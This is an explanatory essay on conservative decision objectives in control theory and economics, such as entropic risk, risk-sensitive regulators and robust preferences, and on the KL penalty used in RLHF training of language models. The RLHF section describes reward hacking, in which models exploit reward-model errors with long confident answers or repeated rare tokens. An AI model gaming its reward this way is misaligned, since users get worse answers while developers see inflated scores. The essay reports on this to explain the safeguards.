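# What risk-sensitive control and robust finance teach about conservative AI objectives

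## What makes an objective conservative?

An objective is a rule for scoring options and choosing among them. The standard rule is expected value, which multiplies each possible payoff of an option by its probability, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. A conservative objective gives up some expected value in exchange for protection against bad outcomes or against the possibility that the probabilities are wrong. Operations researchers and control engineers began studying such objectives in the early 1970s, and macroeconomists and financial mathematicians had taken them up by about 2000. AI developers now have a related problem, because they train language models to score well on an imperfect measure of quality, and a model trained too hard on that measure gets worse at what the developers care about.

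Suppose a person can choose between a sure payoff of 1 and a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2. The gamble's mean is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−5) = 1.4, so an expected-value maximiser takes it. Many people would take the sure payoff instead, and it is far from obvious that they would be wrong.

### The certainty equivalent

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure payoff that an objective values equally. For an expected-value maximiser, it is the mean, here 1.4. Suppose someone instead counts each unit of loss twice as heavily as a unit of gain. Her score for the gamble is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 × 5 = 0.4. A sure 0.4 gets the same score, so 0.4 is her certainty equivalent, and she takes the sure payoff of 1 over the gamble. The risk premium is the mean minus the certainty equivalent, which for her is 1.0. The HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion*, crediting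 the economist John Pratt, defines it as the most income a person would give up to avoid the risk. A person is risk-averse when this premium is positive. The double weight on losses is arbitrary. At a weight of 1.2 she would value the gamble at 1.2 and accept it, and her choice changes at a weight of 1.4.

*Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) gives the everyday example of choosing between two insurance policies for a $10,000 car, one costing $112 with a $2,000 deductible and the other costing $322 with a $100 deductible.

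| Driver's choice | Mean result | Result with no accident (92% likely) | Result with a minor accident (7.5%) | Result with a major accident (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | −$237.50 | $0 | −$2,500 | −$10,000 |
| $112 policy | −$272.00 | −$112 | −$2,112 | −$2,112 |
| $322 policy | −$330.00 | −$322 | −$422 | −$422 |

Most conservative objectives fall between minimizing average loss and minimizing the worst possible loss. For example, a driver who minimizes average loss buys no insurance, while one who minimizes the worst possible loss buys the more expensive policy. The second driver pays $92.50 more on average but never loses more than $422.

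An objective can be made conservative by changing any of the three parts of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists these parts as a utility function that puts a value on each outcome, a probability for each event, and a rule that combines the two by averaging. Counting losses double changes only the utilities, so it stays within the standard theory. So does exponential utility, whose certainty equivalent is called entropic risk. CVaR, which averages only the worst share α of cases, changes the combining rule. A decision maker can also change only the probabilities, though for a different reason.

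### Known odds and doubtful odds

So far, we have taken the 0.2 chance of loss as given. Economists call this choice under risk, meaning that the decision maker knows the relevant probabilities or at least thinks it suitable to act as if she did (Stefánsson, *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*). Roulette is an example, but a horse race is not, because nobody can determine the odds by examining the horses. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), take this contrast from the decision theorists Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann and use it to ask what a careful person should do when her statistical model may be wrong.

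A decision maker who does not mind spread can still have reason to reject the gamble if she doubts the odds. If the chance of loss is p, the mean payoff is 3 − 8p, which is 1.4 at p = 0.2, 1 at p = 0.25, and 0.6 at p = 0.3. Suppose 0.2 is her baseline model, the probability model that she works with but does not fully trust. If she suspects that the true figure may be 0.3, and wants the best mean payoff in the worse of the two cases, she should take the sure payoff.

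An expected-value maximiser would reply that doubt about probabilities is just more probability and deserves no extra penalty. If the 0.3 model has one chance in four of being right, averaging over the models gives an overall chance of loss of 0.225 and a mean of 1.2, so the gamble still wins. The classic case against this view is Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem from 1961. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds red and black in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the known urn whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability can explain this, because preferring the known urn for a bet on red implies that red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, preferring it for black implies the same of black, and the two chances must add to one. Dislike of spread can't explain it either, since the prizes are identical, so the preference is distinct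 from risk aversion. Decision theorists still debate whether it is irrational or sensibly wary.

Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2023) distinguish three layers of uncertainty. In the gamble, risk is the luck of a single play when the chance of loss is known to be 0.2. Model ambiguity is not knowing whether the chance is 0.2 or 0.3. Model misspecification is the possibility that the right model is not among those considered, perhaps because the chance of loss rises each time somebody wins. In experiments with three groups of subjects, Aydogan and colleagues found that people's attitudes differed between the layers. Hansen and Sargent want a similar separation in the theory, between doubt about how to weight the candidate models and doubt about the candidates themselves.

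Misspecification is particularly hard to handle because a decision-maker cannot average over models she has not thought of. A common approach is to consider every model close to the baseline, whatever its form, which requires a measure of closeness.

### KL divergence

The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is the expected log-likelihood ratio between two distributions. For an alternative model q and a baseline p it is

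KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(outcome) × log[ q(outcome) / p(outcome) ].

Take the baseline with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the alternative with 0.7 and 0.3. In natural logarithms,

KL = 0.7 × log(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.2) = −0.093 + 0.122 ≈ 0.028.

Each logarithm compares the probabilities that the two models assign to one outcome, and the weights are the alternative's probabilities. The divergence is therefore the average evidence that one play supplies for the alternative when the alternative is true. A divergence of 0.028 is so small that the expected log-likelihood ratio takes just over a hundred plays to reach log 20, where the data are twenty times as probable under the alternative as under the baseline. For the model with a 0.25 chance of loss, under which the gamble is no better than the sure payoff, the divergence is 0.0074 and the same threshold takes about four hundred plays. It is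 therefore reasonable to still doubt the baseline after watching a hundred plays.

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric (swapping the models above gives 0.026), so it is not strictly a distance, though many researchers call it one. It is infinite if the alternative allows an outcome that the baseline rules out. Robust economics and language-model training both use it to penalize departures from a trusted starting distribution.

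### Decisions in sequence

A single gamble does not show how one decision affects the next, which matters a great deal in control and finance. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of a thermostat that aims at 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A sensible policy here might switch the heater on whenever the temperature is below 70°F. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next temperature, given the current temperature and the action, and are determined by the physics of the room. States, actions, rewards and transition probabilities make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next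 state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the room reached its current temperature.

Dynamic programming solves such a problem backwards. At the last step the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. One step earlier, the best action maximises the immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to, and those values are already in hand. Repeating this back to the start yields a complete policy, and nobody has to compare whole plans. Writing V(s) for the value of state s, each step applies the Bellman equation:

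V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ].

The method relies on the mean of a total being the sum of the means, which lets the decision maker score the future one stage at a time. A conservative objective may or may not allow this. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), Howard and Matheson used the certainty equivalent of the total reward instead of its mean and, for one particular attitude to risk, could still solve the problem stage by stage.

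### How developers train a language model

A language model is also a policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a computer produces an answer by drawing one token after another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts those probabilities. Lambert describes the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train the model to imitate about 10,000 example answers. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers to the same prompt and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for this step. Finally, the language model answers prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

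In its standard form, this is a single-step Markov decision process. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and one reward is given at the end. Training an AI agent to use tools over many steps is closer to the thermostat, because each action changes what the agent sees next.

If developers maximise the learned reward and nothing else, the language model may come to exploit the reward model's errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding a penalty, and Lambert finds the same penalty in most RLHF systems as of 2026. It charges the model for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, usually the model as it stood after the imitation stage. Developers then maximise

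E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score and π the model in training. In practice they estimate the KL term token by token, from the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to each token.

The KL coefficient β determines how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores B one point higher. Reversing the two probabilities raises the expected reward by 0.6, and the KL divergence of the change is 0.83. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.083, much less than the gain in reward, so the reversal improves the objective. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.83, which exceeds the gain, so the reversal is worse than no change.

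The penalty is meant to contain reward hacking, in which the language model's reward-model score rises while its true quality stays the same or even falls. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well but help nobody, and the repetition of rare tokens that raise the score because of a quirk in the reward model's training. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A reward-hacking model may still score very well on new prompts, because the fault is in the reward model.

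In a 2022 experiment that Lambert recounts, Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. By about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. If anything, this test understates the problem, because a bias shared by the human judges would have appeared in both halves of the data and raised both scores.

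Hacking can occur without training the language model. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N answers to a prompt and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. If the answers are equally good and their scores differ only through error, the user gets the one with the most overestimated score, and that overestimate tends to grow with N.

One natural response is pessimism, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, describe as lowering the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. Developers often gauge this uncertainty by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. Suppose four of five models score an answer at 3 and the fifth scores it at −5, while all five score a duller answer at 1. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.4, so the developer again faces a choice between a gamble and a sure payoff.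 But here the quality of the answer is already fixed, and the developer is uncertain only about which model to believe.

### How caution can fail

Three problems with conservative objectives recur across control theory, economics and finance. The decision maker may be too cautious, rejecting options that nearly anyone would want or doing nothing at all. She may be time-inconsistent, choosing the plan that her objective ranks best today and finding partway through that the same objective now ranks another higher. And her choice may be sensitive to a parameter, such as the extra weight on losses or the coefficient β, that she has no agreed way to set.

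## How does exponential-utility control work, and where does it break down?

Exponential utility assigns a payoff the value −exp(−γ × payoff). Utility rises with the payoff but flattens at a rate set by the risk-aversion coefficient γ, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. Howard and Matheson used this utility in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, and control engineers built a large theory on it over the next two decades. For one standard class of problems, the theory gives the best controller in closed form, as well as the value of γ beyond which every controller has an expected utility of negative infinity.

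### Entropic risk

Entropic risk is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility:

CE = −(1/γ) log E[ exp(−γ × payoff) ].

For the opening gamble on 3 or −5, two values of γ give

γ = 0.05: CE = −20 × log(0.8e^(−0.15) + 0.2e^(0.25)) = −20 × log(0.9454) ≈ 1.12

γ = 0.1: CE = −10 × log(0.8e^(−0.3) + 0.2e^(0.5)) = −10 × log(0.9224) ≈ 0.81.

Someone with γ = 0.05 therefore prefers the gamble to a sure payoff of 1, while someone with γ = 0.1 prefers the sure payoff. The preference switches at about γ = 0.07. The certainty equivalent approaches the mean, 1.4, as γ shrinks to zero, and falls towards the worst outcome, −5, as γ grows. At γ = 1 it is already −3.39.

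A short expansion shows what the formula penalises. For small γ, exp(−γX) is about 1 − γX + γ²X²/2. Taking the expectation, then the logarithm to second order, and dividing by −γ leaves

CE ≈ E[X] − (γ/2) Var[X].

Entropic risk is thus roughly the mean minus γ/2 times the variance, and exactly that when the payoff is Gaussian. The gamble's variance is 10.24, so the approximation gives 1.14 at γ = 0.05 and 0.89 at γ = 0.1. The true values are lower because the approximation omits the later terms of the expansion, the first of which lowers the value of gambles whose bad outcomes are rare and large. For costs the signs flip, so the entropic cost (1/γ) log E[exp(γ × cost)] is roughly the mean plus γ/2 times the variance.

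### Why exponential utility suits sequential problems

Adding 100 to both outcomes of the gamble adds exactly 100 to its entropic certainty equivalent. A rich person and a poor one with the same γ would therefore make the same choice, which is doubtful as a description of people. But it is very convenient in a sequential problem, because

E[ exp(−γ × (past + future)) ] = exp(−γ × past) × E[ exp(−γ × future) ].

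The past contributes a positive factor that multiplies every option equally, so it cannot change which action is best now. With most other utility functions, the decision maker would have to carry her accumulated reward along as an extra part of the state. With this one, the Bellman equation needs a single change, which is to replace the average value of the next state by its certainty equivalent:

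V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) − (1/γ) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) × exp(−γV(s′)) ].

This equation handles problems of fixed length. For problems without an end, Howard and Matheson gave a policy iteration method that finds the unchanging policy with the highest certainty equivalent per period.

### The risk-sensitive regulator

Howard and Matheson's method works through a list of states, but temperatures, positions and prices vary continuously. For such quantities, Jacobson's *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (1973) gives an exact solution when the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. The solution is a regulator, a controller that holds a system near a target.

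Let x be a room's deviation from its target temperature, u the heating or cooling that the controller applies, and w a random shock with mean zero and variance 1. The next deviation is x′ = x + u + w. Each step adds a cost of (x² + u²)/2, which penalises both discomfort and energy use, and penalises large amounts disproportionately. The controller minimises the entropic cost of the total.

Working backwards, suppose that the cost of everything from the next step onward is Px′²/2 plus a constant. This holds at the end, where only x²/2 remains to pay and P = 1. Before the shock arrives, x′ is Gaussian with mean m = x + u and variance 1. Completing the square in the Gaussian integral gives its entropic cost:

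(1/γ) log E[ exp(γPx′²/2) ] = P̃m²/2 − (1/2γ) log(1 − γP), where P̃ = P/(1 − γP).

The last term does not depend on u, so it does not affect the decision. An ordinary regulator would have P where this one has P̃, so risk aversion affects the decision only by inflating P, as if tomorrow's deviation were penalized more heavily than it is.

The controller next chooses u to minimise u²/2 + P̃(x + u)²/2. Setting the derivative to zero gives

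u = −[ P̃/(1 + P̃) ] × x.

The fraction in brackets is the feedback gain, the share of the deviation that the controller tries to remove at each step. Putting this u back into the cost gives another multiple of x²/2, now with

P (one step earlier) = 1 + P̃/(1 + P̃).

The quadratic form therefore carries over from each step to the one before, and the gain is P − 1. This update is a Riccati recursion, modified by the tilde. Far from the end of the problem P stops changing, and solving for that steady state gives

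P = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 1/(1 − γ)).

| γ | Feedback gain | Variance of x | Variance of u | Mean cost per step | Entropic cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 1.17 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.758 | 1.06 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.884 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 (limit) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | infinite |

The table gives long-run values, and each entropic cost is calculated using the γ in its row. As γ rises, the controller corrects more strongly, using more energy to keep the temperature steadier. At a gain of 1, it corrects for the whole deviation at every step, leaving only the latest shock, and its average cost is 24% higher than the ordinary regulator's.

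With several states and controls the steps are the same, with matrices in place of numbers. Stanford University's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, a set of lecture slides, writes the dynamics as x′ = Ax + Bu + w, where w has covariance W, and the stage cost as (xᵀQx + uᵀRu)/2. Given P for the next step, the recursion computes

P̃ = P + γP(W⁻¹ − γP)⁻¹P

K = −(R + BᵀP̃B)⁻¹BᵀP̃A

P (one step earlier) = Q + KᵀRK + (A + BK)ᵀP̃(A + BK),

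and the best control is u = Kx.

Jacobson pointed out that the noise covariance W appears in the first line. An ordinary linear-quadratic regulator obeys the certainty equivalence principle, which means its best action is the one it would take if every future shock were zero, so the size of the noise affects the expected cost but not the control. (Despite the name, this principle has little to do with the certainty equivalent of a gamble.) Under exponential utility the principle fails, and the best controller depends on the noise level. In the scalar example, only the product of γ and the noise variance matters, so quadrupling the variance changes the gain exactly as quadrupling γ would.

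Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, recovered much of the lost convenience by proving modified versions of the certainty equivalence principle and the separation theorem. The separation theorem lets an engineer design the state estimator and the controller separately. The best control remains linear even when the controller has only noisy measurements of the state. A variant of the Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a changing state from such measurements, supplies the estimate.

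### What the extra cost buys

The Stanford slides include a larger example with a chain of linked states. The objective penalizes only the final value of the last state and the use of controls, with control weights that differ along the chain. The shocks also differ in size. The slides compare the controllers designed for three values of γ.

| Controller designed for | Mean cost | Standard deviation of cost | Entropic cost at γ = 1.25 | Entropic cost at γ = 2 |
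|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0.32 | 0.387 | 0.511 | 1.062 |
| γ = 1.25 | 0.33 | 0.354 | 0.474 | 0.792 |
| γ = 2 | 0.39 | 0.348 | 0.510 | 0.735 |

Raising γ from 0 to 1.25 looks worthwhile, since the mean cost rises by less than 5% and the standard deviation falls by 8%. Raising it further to 2 adds about 15% more to the mean and lowers the standard deviation by only 2%. The entropic cost at γ = 2 still improves because it depends heavily on rare, very high-cost runs, which barely affect the standard deviation. Anyone who cares about spread rather than extremes would stop at 1.25 or lower.

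Someone who cares only about mean and variance should not use this regulator, except as an approximation for small γ. *Exact Variance of Random Return in Distributional LQR and Its Application* (2026) compared exponential-utility controllers for a vehicle-steering problem with controllers designed directly for mean and variance. All the exponential-utility controllers lay strictly above the frontier of best attainable combinations, so for each one, some other controller had a lower mean cost at the same variance. Each is still optimal for its own objective, which also depends on higher moments of the cost.

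### Neurotic breakdown

The formula P̃ = P/(1 − γP) works only while γP is below 1. In the scalar example, the steady-state P is 2 when γ = 0.5, so γP reaches 1 at that value. For any larger γ, every controller has infinite entropic cost over a long enough horizon, which Whittle called "neurotic breakdown". A horizon of two steps is long enough at γ = 0.6, and four steps at γ = 0.51.

The cause is a race between two exponentials. A shock of size w has a probability density proportional to exp(−w²/2), which shrinks extremely fast. The cost of the shock grows like Pw²/2, and the objective takes its exponential, exp(γPw²/2). The contribution of shocks of size w to the expectation is therefore proportional to

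exp( (γP − 1) × w²/2 ).

If γP is less than 1, the contributions shrink as the shocks get larger, and the expectation is finite. If γP is 1.2, a shock five standard deviations from the mean contributes about 12 times as much as one near zero, and a shock ten standard deviations away contributes about 22,000 times as much, so the expectation is infinite. No control can prevent this, because the controller acts before it observes the shock, and even the best response afterwards leaves a cost that grows with w².

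Just below the threshold, the regulator is quite sensible, with a gain slightly under 1 and a mean cost slightly under 1 per step. Crossing the threshold doesn't change the room, so the same regulator would work as well above it. But the objective then gives an infinite score both to that regulator and to a controller that does nothing, so it provides no basis for choosing between them.

Breakdown also depends on assuming that shocks can be arbitrarily large. The two-outcome gamble has a finite certainty equivalent at every γ, and Roulet, Fazel and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm*, point out that the objective is well defined for any γ if the dynamics are bounded. An engineer could therefore get a finite answer by capping the noise at some huge value. This would help little, because above the threshold the answer would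 depend mainly on where she put the cap, and nobody has data on ten-standard-deviation shocks to guide that choice.

Performance can deteriorate before the threshold. In a simulation with noisy measurements, *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) raised the exponential parameter step by step. Up to 0.006, higher values made the state steadier but required more control effort. Beyond 0.006, the extra caution increased the penalties for both the state and control effort. The paper's alternative controller, which handles risk through a constraint, stayed well behaved at every setting and matched the exponential regulator's state penalties at 0.006 with less control effort.

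The threshold is a general feature of these problems. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) recovers the regulator's Riccati equation, and a similar condition on γ and the noise, as a special case of a more general theory. In portfolio management, *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Risk-Sensitive Benchmarked Investment Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Lleo and Runggaldier, 2026) relates its conditions for a solution to the risk-resistance condition from control theory. Risk-seeking objectives, which have negative γ, also have a threshold. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) defines "euphoric breakdown" as the case where lowering γ far enough sends the optimal cost to minus infinity.

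### A game against nature

The regulator has a second interpretation, which Jacobson had already noticed in 1973. Replace the random shock by one that an imaginary opponent, "nature", chooses in order to raise the controller's cost. Nature pays w²/(2γ) for a shock of size w, so a low γ makes shocks expensive. For a given m = x + u, nature solves

max over w of [ P(m + w)²/2 − w²/(2γ) ].

The opponent's best shock is w = γPm/(1 − γP), and the maximum is P̃m²/2, with the same P̃ as before. The controller therefore chooses the same u, with the same gain, whether it minimises entropic cost under random shocks or ordinary cost against this opponent. Roulet and colleagues state the general result that the two problems have the same solutions when the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic.

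Whittle's modified certainty equivalence follows from this. The risk-sensitive regulator plans as if the next shock will be the one nature would choose, whereas the ordinary regulator assumes it will be zero. In the scalar example that shock is −γu, so at γ = 0.4 the controller acts as though the next shock will push the room further off target by 35% of its present deviation. Vitale (2013), in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents*, calls this a "pessimistic choice mechanism" and traces it to Whittle (1990). The penalty w²/(2γ) is also 1/γ times the KL divergence between the shifted noise and the original, which is why nature's shock can represent a wrong model as well as bad luck.

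In the game, nature gains about Pw²/2 from a very large shock w and incurs a penalty of w²/(2γ). Control breaks down once γP exceeds 1, because the gain then grows faster than the penalty and nature increases the shock without limit.

### The link to H-infinity control

In the 1980s, engineers who distrusted their noise models developed H-infinity control, which treats disturbances as arbitrary signals, without probabilities, and bounds how much the system can amplify them. In the scalar example with x starting at 0, the H-infinity norm is the square root of the largest ratio of total x² + u² to total w² over all sequences of shocks. The designer looks for a controller that keeps this norm below a chosen bound.

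The game connects this to risk aversion. If the system starts at x = 0, nature can win nothing against the steady-state regulator for a given γ, so the total of x² + u² cannot exceed 1/γ times the total of w². For the regulators in the first table, the largest ratio of the first total to the second is 3.62 at γ = 0, 2.74 at γ = 0.25 and 2.28 at γ = 0.4. It falls to 2 at γ = 0.5, the lowest any controller can achieve. Neurotic breakdown therefore occurs exactly where the designer asks for a tighter limit than any controller can guarantee.

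Many controllers may satisfy a given H∞-norm bound. Glover and Doyle's *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound* (1988) describes all of them with two Riccati equations. Their *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers* (1988) shows that the one that maximises a certain entropy integral is the steady-state risk-sensitive regulator. So a designer who trusts the Gaussian model but dislikes risk can arrive at the same controller as one who assumes nothing about the noise and designs for the worst case. This is reassuring about the controller, but it also means that watching the controller would not reveal which reason its designer had.

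### The trouble with discounting

Economists normally discount, multiplying a cost t periods ahead by δᵗ for some δ below 1. Whittle's method had no discounting, and Vitale gives this as the reason that few economists used it. The obvious repair is to put the discounted total into the entropic formula:

(1/γ) log E[ exp( γ × Σ δᵗ × costₜ ) ].

With discounting, a cost t periods ahead enters the exponential with weight γδᵗ, so the risk-aversion coefficient shrinks along with the cost. The controller is strongly risk-averse about the near future and almost indifferent to risk in the far future, so its rule must change over time even if the system doesn't. Hopkins (1994), in *Exponential linear quadratic optimal control with discounting*, presented the problem as an odd case in which the best control varies over time despite constant coefficients and an infinite horizon. Hansen and Sargent (2014),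 in *Discounted Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Control*, first published in 1995, write that the effects of the risk parameter "wear off" until only the ordinary regulator remains.

In the room example with δ = 0.95 and γ = 0.4, the gain starts at 0.85. After fourteen periods, the effective γ has halved and the gain is about 0.70. The gain eventually settles at 0.60, the same as for a discounting controller with no risk aversion.

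*Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) studies the same effect in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. The best policy can change from step to step, but there is always an optimal policy that stops changing after a finite number of steps. If γ is close enough to zero, a policy that never changes is optimal. The drift therefore causes limited trouble in small problems, but it causes more for a macroeconomist who wants to fit a single decision rule to decades of data.

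Hansen and Sargent removed the drift by changing where the discount goes. They dropped the entropic cost of the whole discounted total and defined the objective recursively, with the entropic adjustment applied afresh at every step and the discount factor outside it:

V(x) = min over u of [ cost(x, u) + (δ/γ) log E[ exp(γV(x′)) ] ].

The same γ now applies to next period's value, however far ahead that period is. In the room example, the gain is 0.88 in every period. *Stochastic Optimal Growth Model with Risk Sensitive Preferences* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2015) proves that an unchanging optimal policy also exists in a model of economic growth with unbounded shocks, where a planner has preferences of this form.

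The drawback of this change is that the recursive objective is no longer the expected utility of any discounted total. It penalizes risk in the next period's value, reassessed each period, which can differ from penalizing risk in the final sum. Vitale adds that Hansen and Sargent's version cannot handle a state that the controller observes only through noisy signals, so he moves the discount factor inside the exponential to handle that case. When the controller observes the state perfectly, his criterion is equivalent to theirs with a rescaled γ. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* (2024) cite Whittle for the more general point that the solution depends on how one interprets discounting.

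## Why does aversion to risk amount to distrust of one's model?

Someone who maximises exponential utility and trusts her baseline model makes the same choices as someone who doesn't mind variation in payoffs but fears that the baseline is wrong. For the regulator, this equivalence appeared as a game in which nature picks each shock. It holds for any payoff with a finite entropic risk and can be proved in a few lines.

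### The variational formula

Write p for the baseline model, q for any other model of the same outcomes, and X for the payoff. Then

−(1/γ) log E_p[ exp(−γX) ] = min over q of { E_q[X] + (1/γ) KL(q ‖ p) }.

The left side is entropic risk. The right side is the minimum, over models, of the mean payoff plus a penalty of 1/γ for each unit of KL divergence from the baseline.

To prove the formula, let Z = E_p[exp(−γX)] and define a tilted model that gives each outcome, with payoff x, the probability

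q*(x) = p(x) × exp(−γx) / Z.

Substituting q* into the definition of KL divergence gives, for every q,

KL(q ‖ q*) = KL(q ‖ p) + γE_q[X] + log Z.

Dividing by γ and rearranging,

E_q[X] + (1/γ) KL(q ‖ p) = −(1/γ) log Z + (1/γ) KL(q ‖ q*).

The first term on the right is the entropic risk, which does not depend on q. The last term is never negative and is zero only when q = q*. The minimum over q is therefore the entropic risk, and the tilted model q* attains it.

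The factor exp(−γx) shifts probability towards low payoffs. Hansen and Sargent, following James Bucklew, call this a statistical version of Murphy's law. In the opening gamble the two payoffs differ by 8, so tilting multiplies the odds of a loss by exp(8γ). At γ = 0.1 this multiplier is 2.23, which raises the chance of a loss from 0.20 to 0.357. The table compares this model with some others that nature could have chosen.

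| Chance of loss under q | Expected payoff | Penalty at γ = 0.1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 (baseline) | 1.40 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 0.300 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| 0.357 (tilted model) | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 0.400 | −0.20 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.500 | −1.00 | 2.23 | 1.23 |

The lowest sum, 0.81, is the certainty equivalent that the exponential formula gave earlier using the baseline alone.

If the payoff is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², tilting lowers the mean by γσ² and leaves the variance unchanged. The penalty adds back half of that loss, leaving μ − γσ²/2, the mean-variance formula from before. In the regulator, the cost is quadratic in the shock, so tilting also raises the shock's variance, from 1 to 1/(1 − γP). At γ = 0.4, the raised variance is about 4.1. Neurotic breakdown occurs once γP reaches 1, because the tilted density then has an infinite integral and no worst-case model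 exists.

With the signs reversed, the same formula describes the KL-penalised training of language models.

### Multiplier and constraint preferences

Macroeconomists usually assume rational expectations, which means that the people in a model know the true probabilities. Yet economists often distrust their own models. Many seasonally adjust their data, for example, because they know that their models fit seasonal movements badly. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) gives the people in the model similar doubts by assigning them multiplier preferences. These preferences rank actions by the right side of the variational formula, with payoffs measured in utility. The coefficient γ measures distrust of the baseline, and γ = 0 means complete trust.

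This reading comes with a guarantee. Since the entropic risk is a minimum over all models, every model q satisfies

E_q[X] ≥ entropic risk − (1/γ) KL(q ‖ p).

For the gamble, the mean payoff is at least 0.81 − 10 × KL at γ = 0.1, and at least 1.12 − 20 × KL at γ = 0.05. A more distrustful decision maker has a lower initial guarantee, but that guarantee falls more slowly as the baseline gets worse. Hansen and Sargent found a similar pattern in Laurence Ball's 1999 model of monetary policy. The ordinary optimal rule did best when the model was right, while two rules designed with some distrust of the model did better under the distortions they were meant to guard against.

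Constraint preferences replace the penalty with a fixed budget η. The decision maker considers every model whose KL divergence from the baseline is at most η, and ranks actions by their worst expected payoff. With a budget of 0.067, the worst model for the gamble again has a 0.357 chance of loss, but the gamble's value is now 0.14 because there is no penalty to add back. This decision maker would take a sure 0.5 over the gamble, while one with multiplier preferences at γ = 0.1 would keep the gamble.

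Multiplier preferences and a fixed KL budget can still lead to the same choice in a given decision. Suppose an investor chooses a stake s, receives s times the gamble's payoff, and pays a cost of s²/2. If she trusts the baseline, she chooses 1.4. With multiplier preferences at γ = 0.1, she chooses 0.64, and the chance of loss under the worst-case model is 0.295. That model's KL divergence from the baseline is 0.0254, and an investor with a KL budget of exactly this size also chooses 0.64.

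In *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002) proved that for any constraint problem, some γ gives the same solution. To go from γ to a budget, they needed the result to be the same whether the decision maker or nature moves first. The investor's problem meets this condition because her objective is concave in the stake and convex in the model.

The match holds for one problem at a time. If the gamble's payoffs double to 6 and −10, the investor with the KL budget fears the same model as before and doubles her stake to 1.28. The investor with multiplier preferences, who started with the same stake, cuts hers to 0.47, because with larger payoffs a larger distortion does enough harm to outweigh its penalty. An economist who treats the penalty and the budget as interchangeable can therefore get even the direction of a policy response wrong.

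Applied work mostly uses the penalty because it is easier to compute. In a problem with many periods, a KL budget has to be divided among future dates, which requires an extra state variable and some care to keep plans time-consistent.

### Maxmin and variational preferences

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already developed a more general theory in 1989. Their maxmin expected utility lets a person hold any closed, convex set of models and judges each action by its lowest expected utility over the set. Constraint preferences are the case where the set is a KL ball. In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini generalised this to variational preferences, which value an action at

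min over q of { E_q[X] + c(q) },

where c is any convex cost function, subject to mild conditions, that is zero for at least one model.

| Preferences | Cost c(q) | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0 at the baseline, infinite elsewhere | 1.40 |
| Multiplier, γ = 0.1 | 10 × KL(q ‖ p) | 0.81 |
| Maxmin, chance of loss from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 in that range, infinite outside | 0.60 |
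| Constraint, budget 0.067 | 0 within the budget, infinite beyond it | 0.14 |

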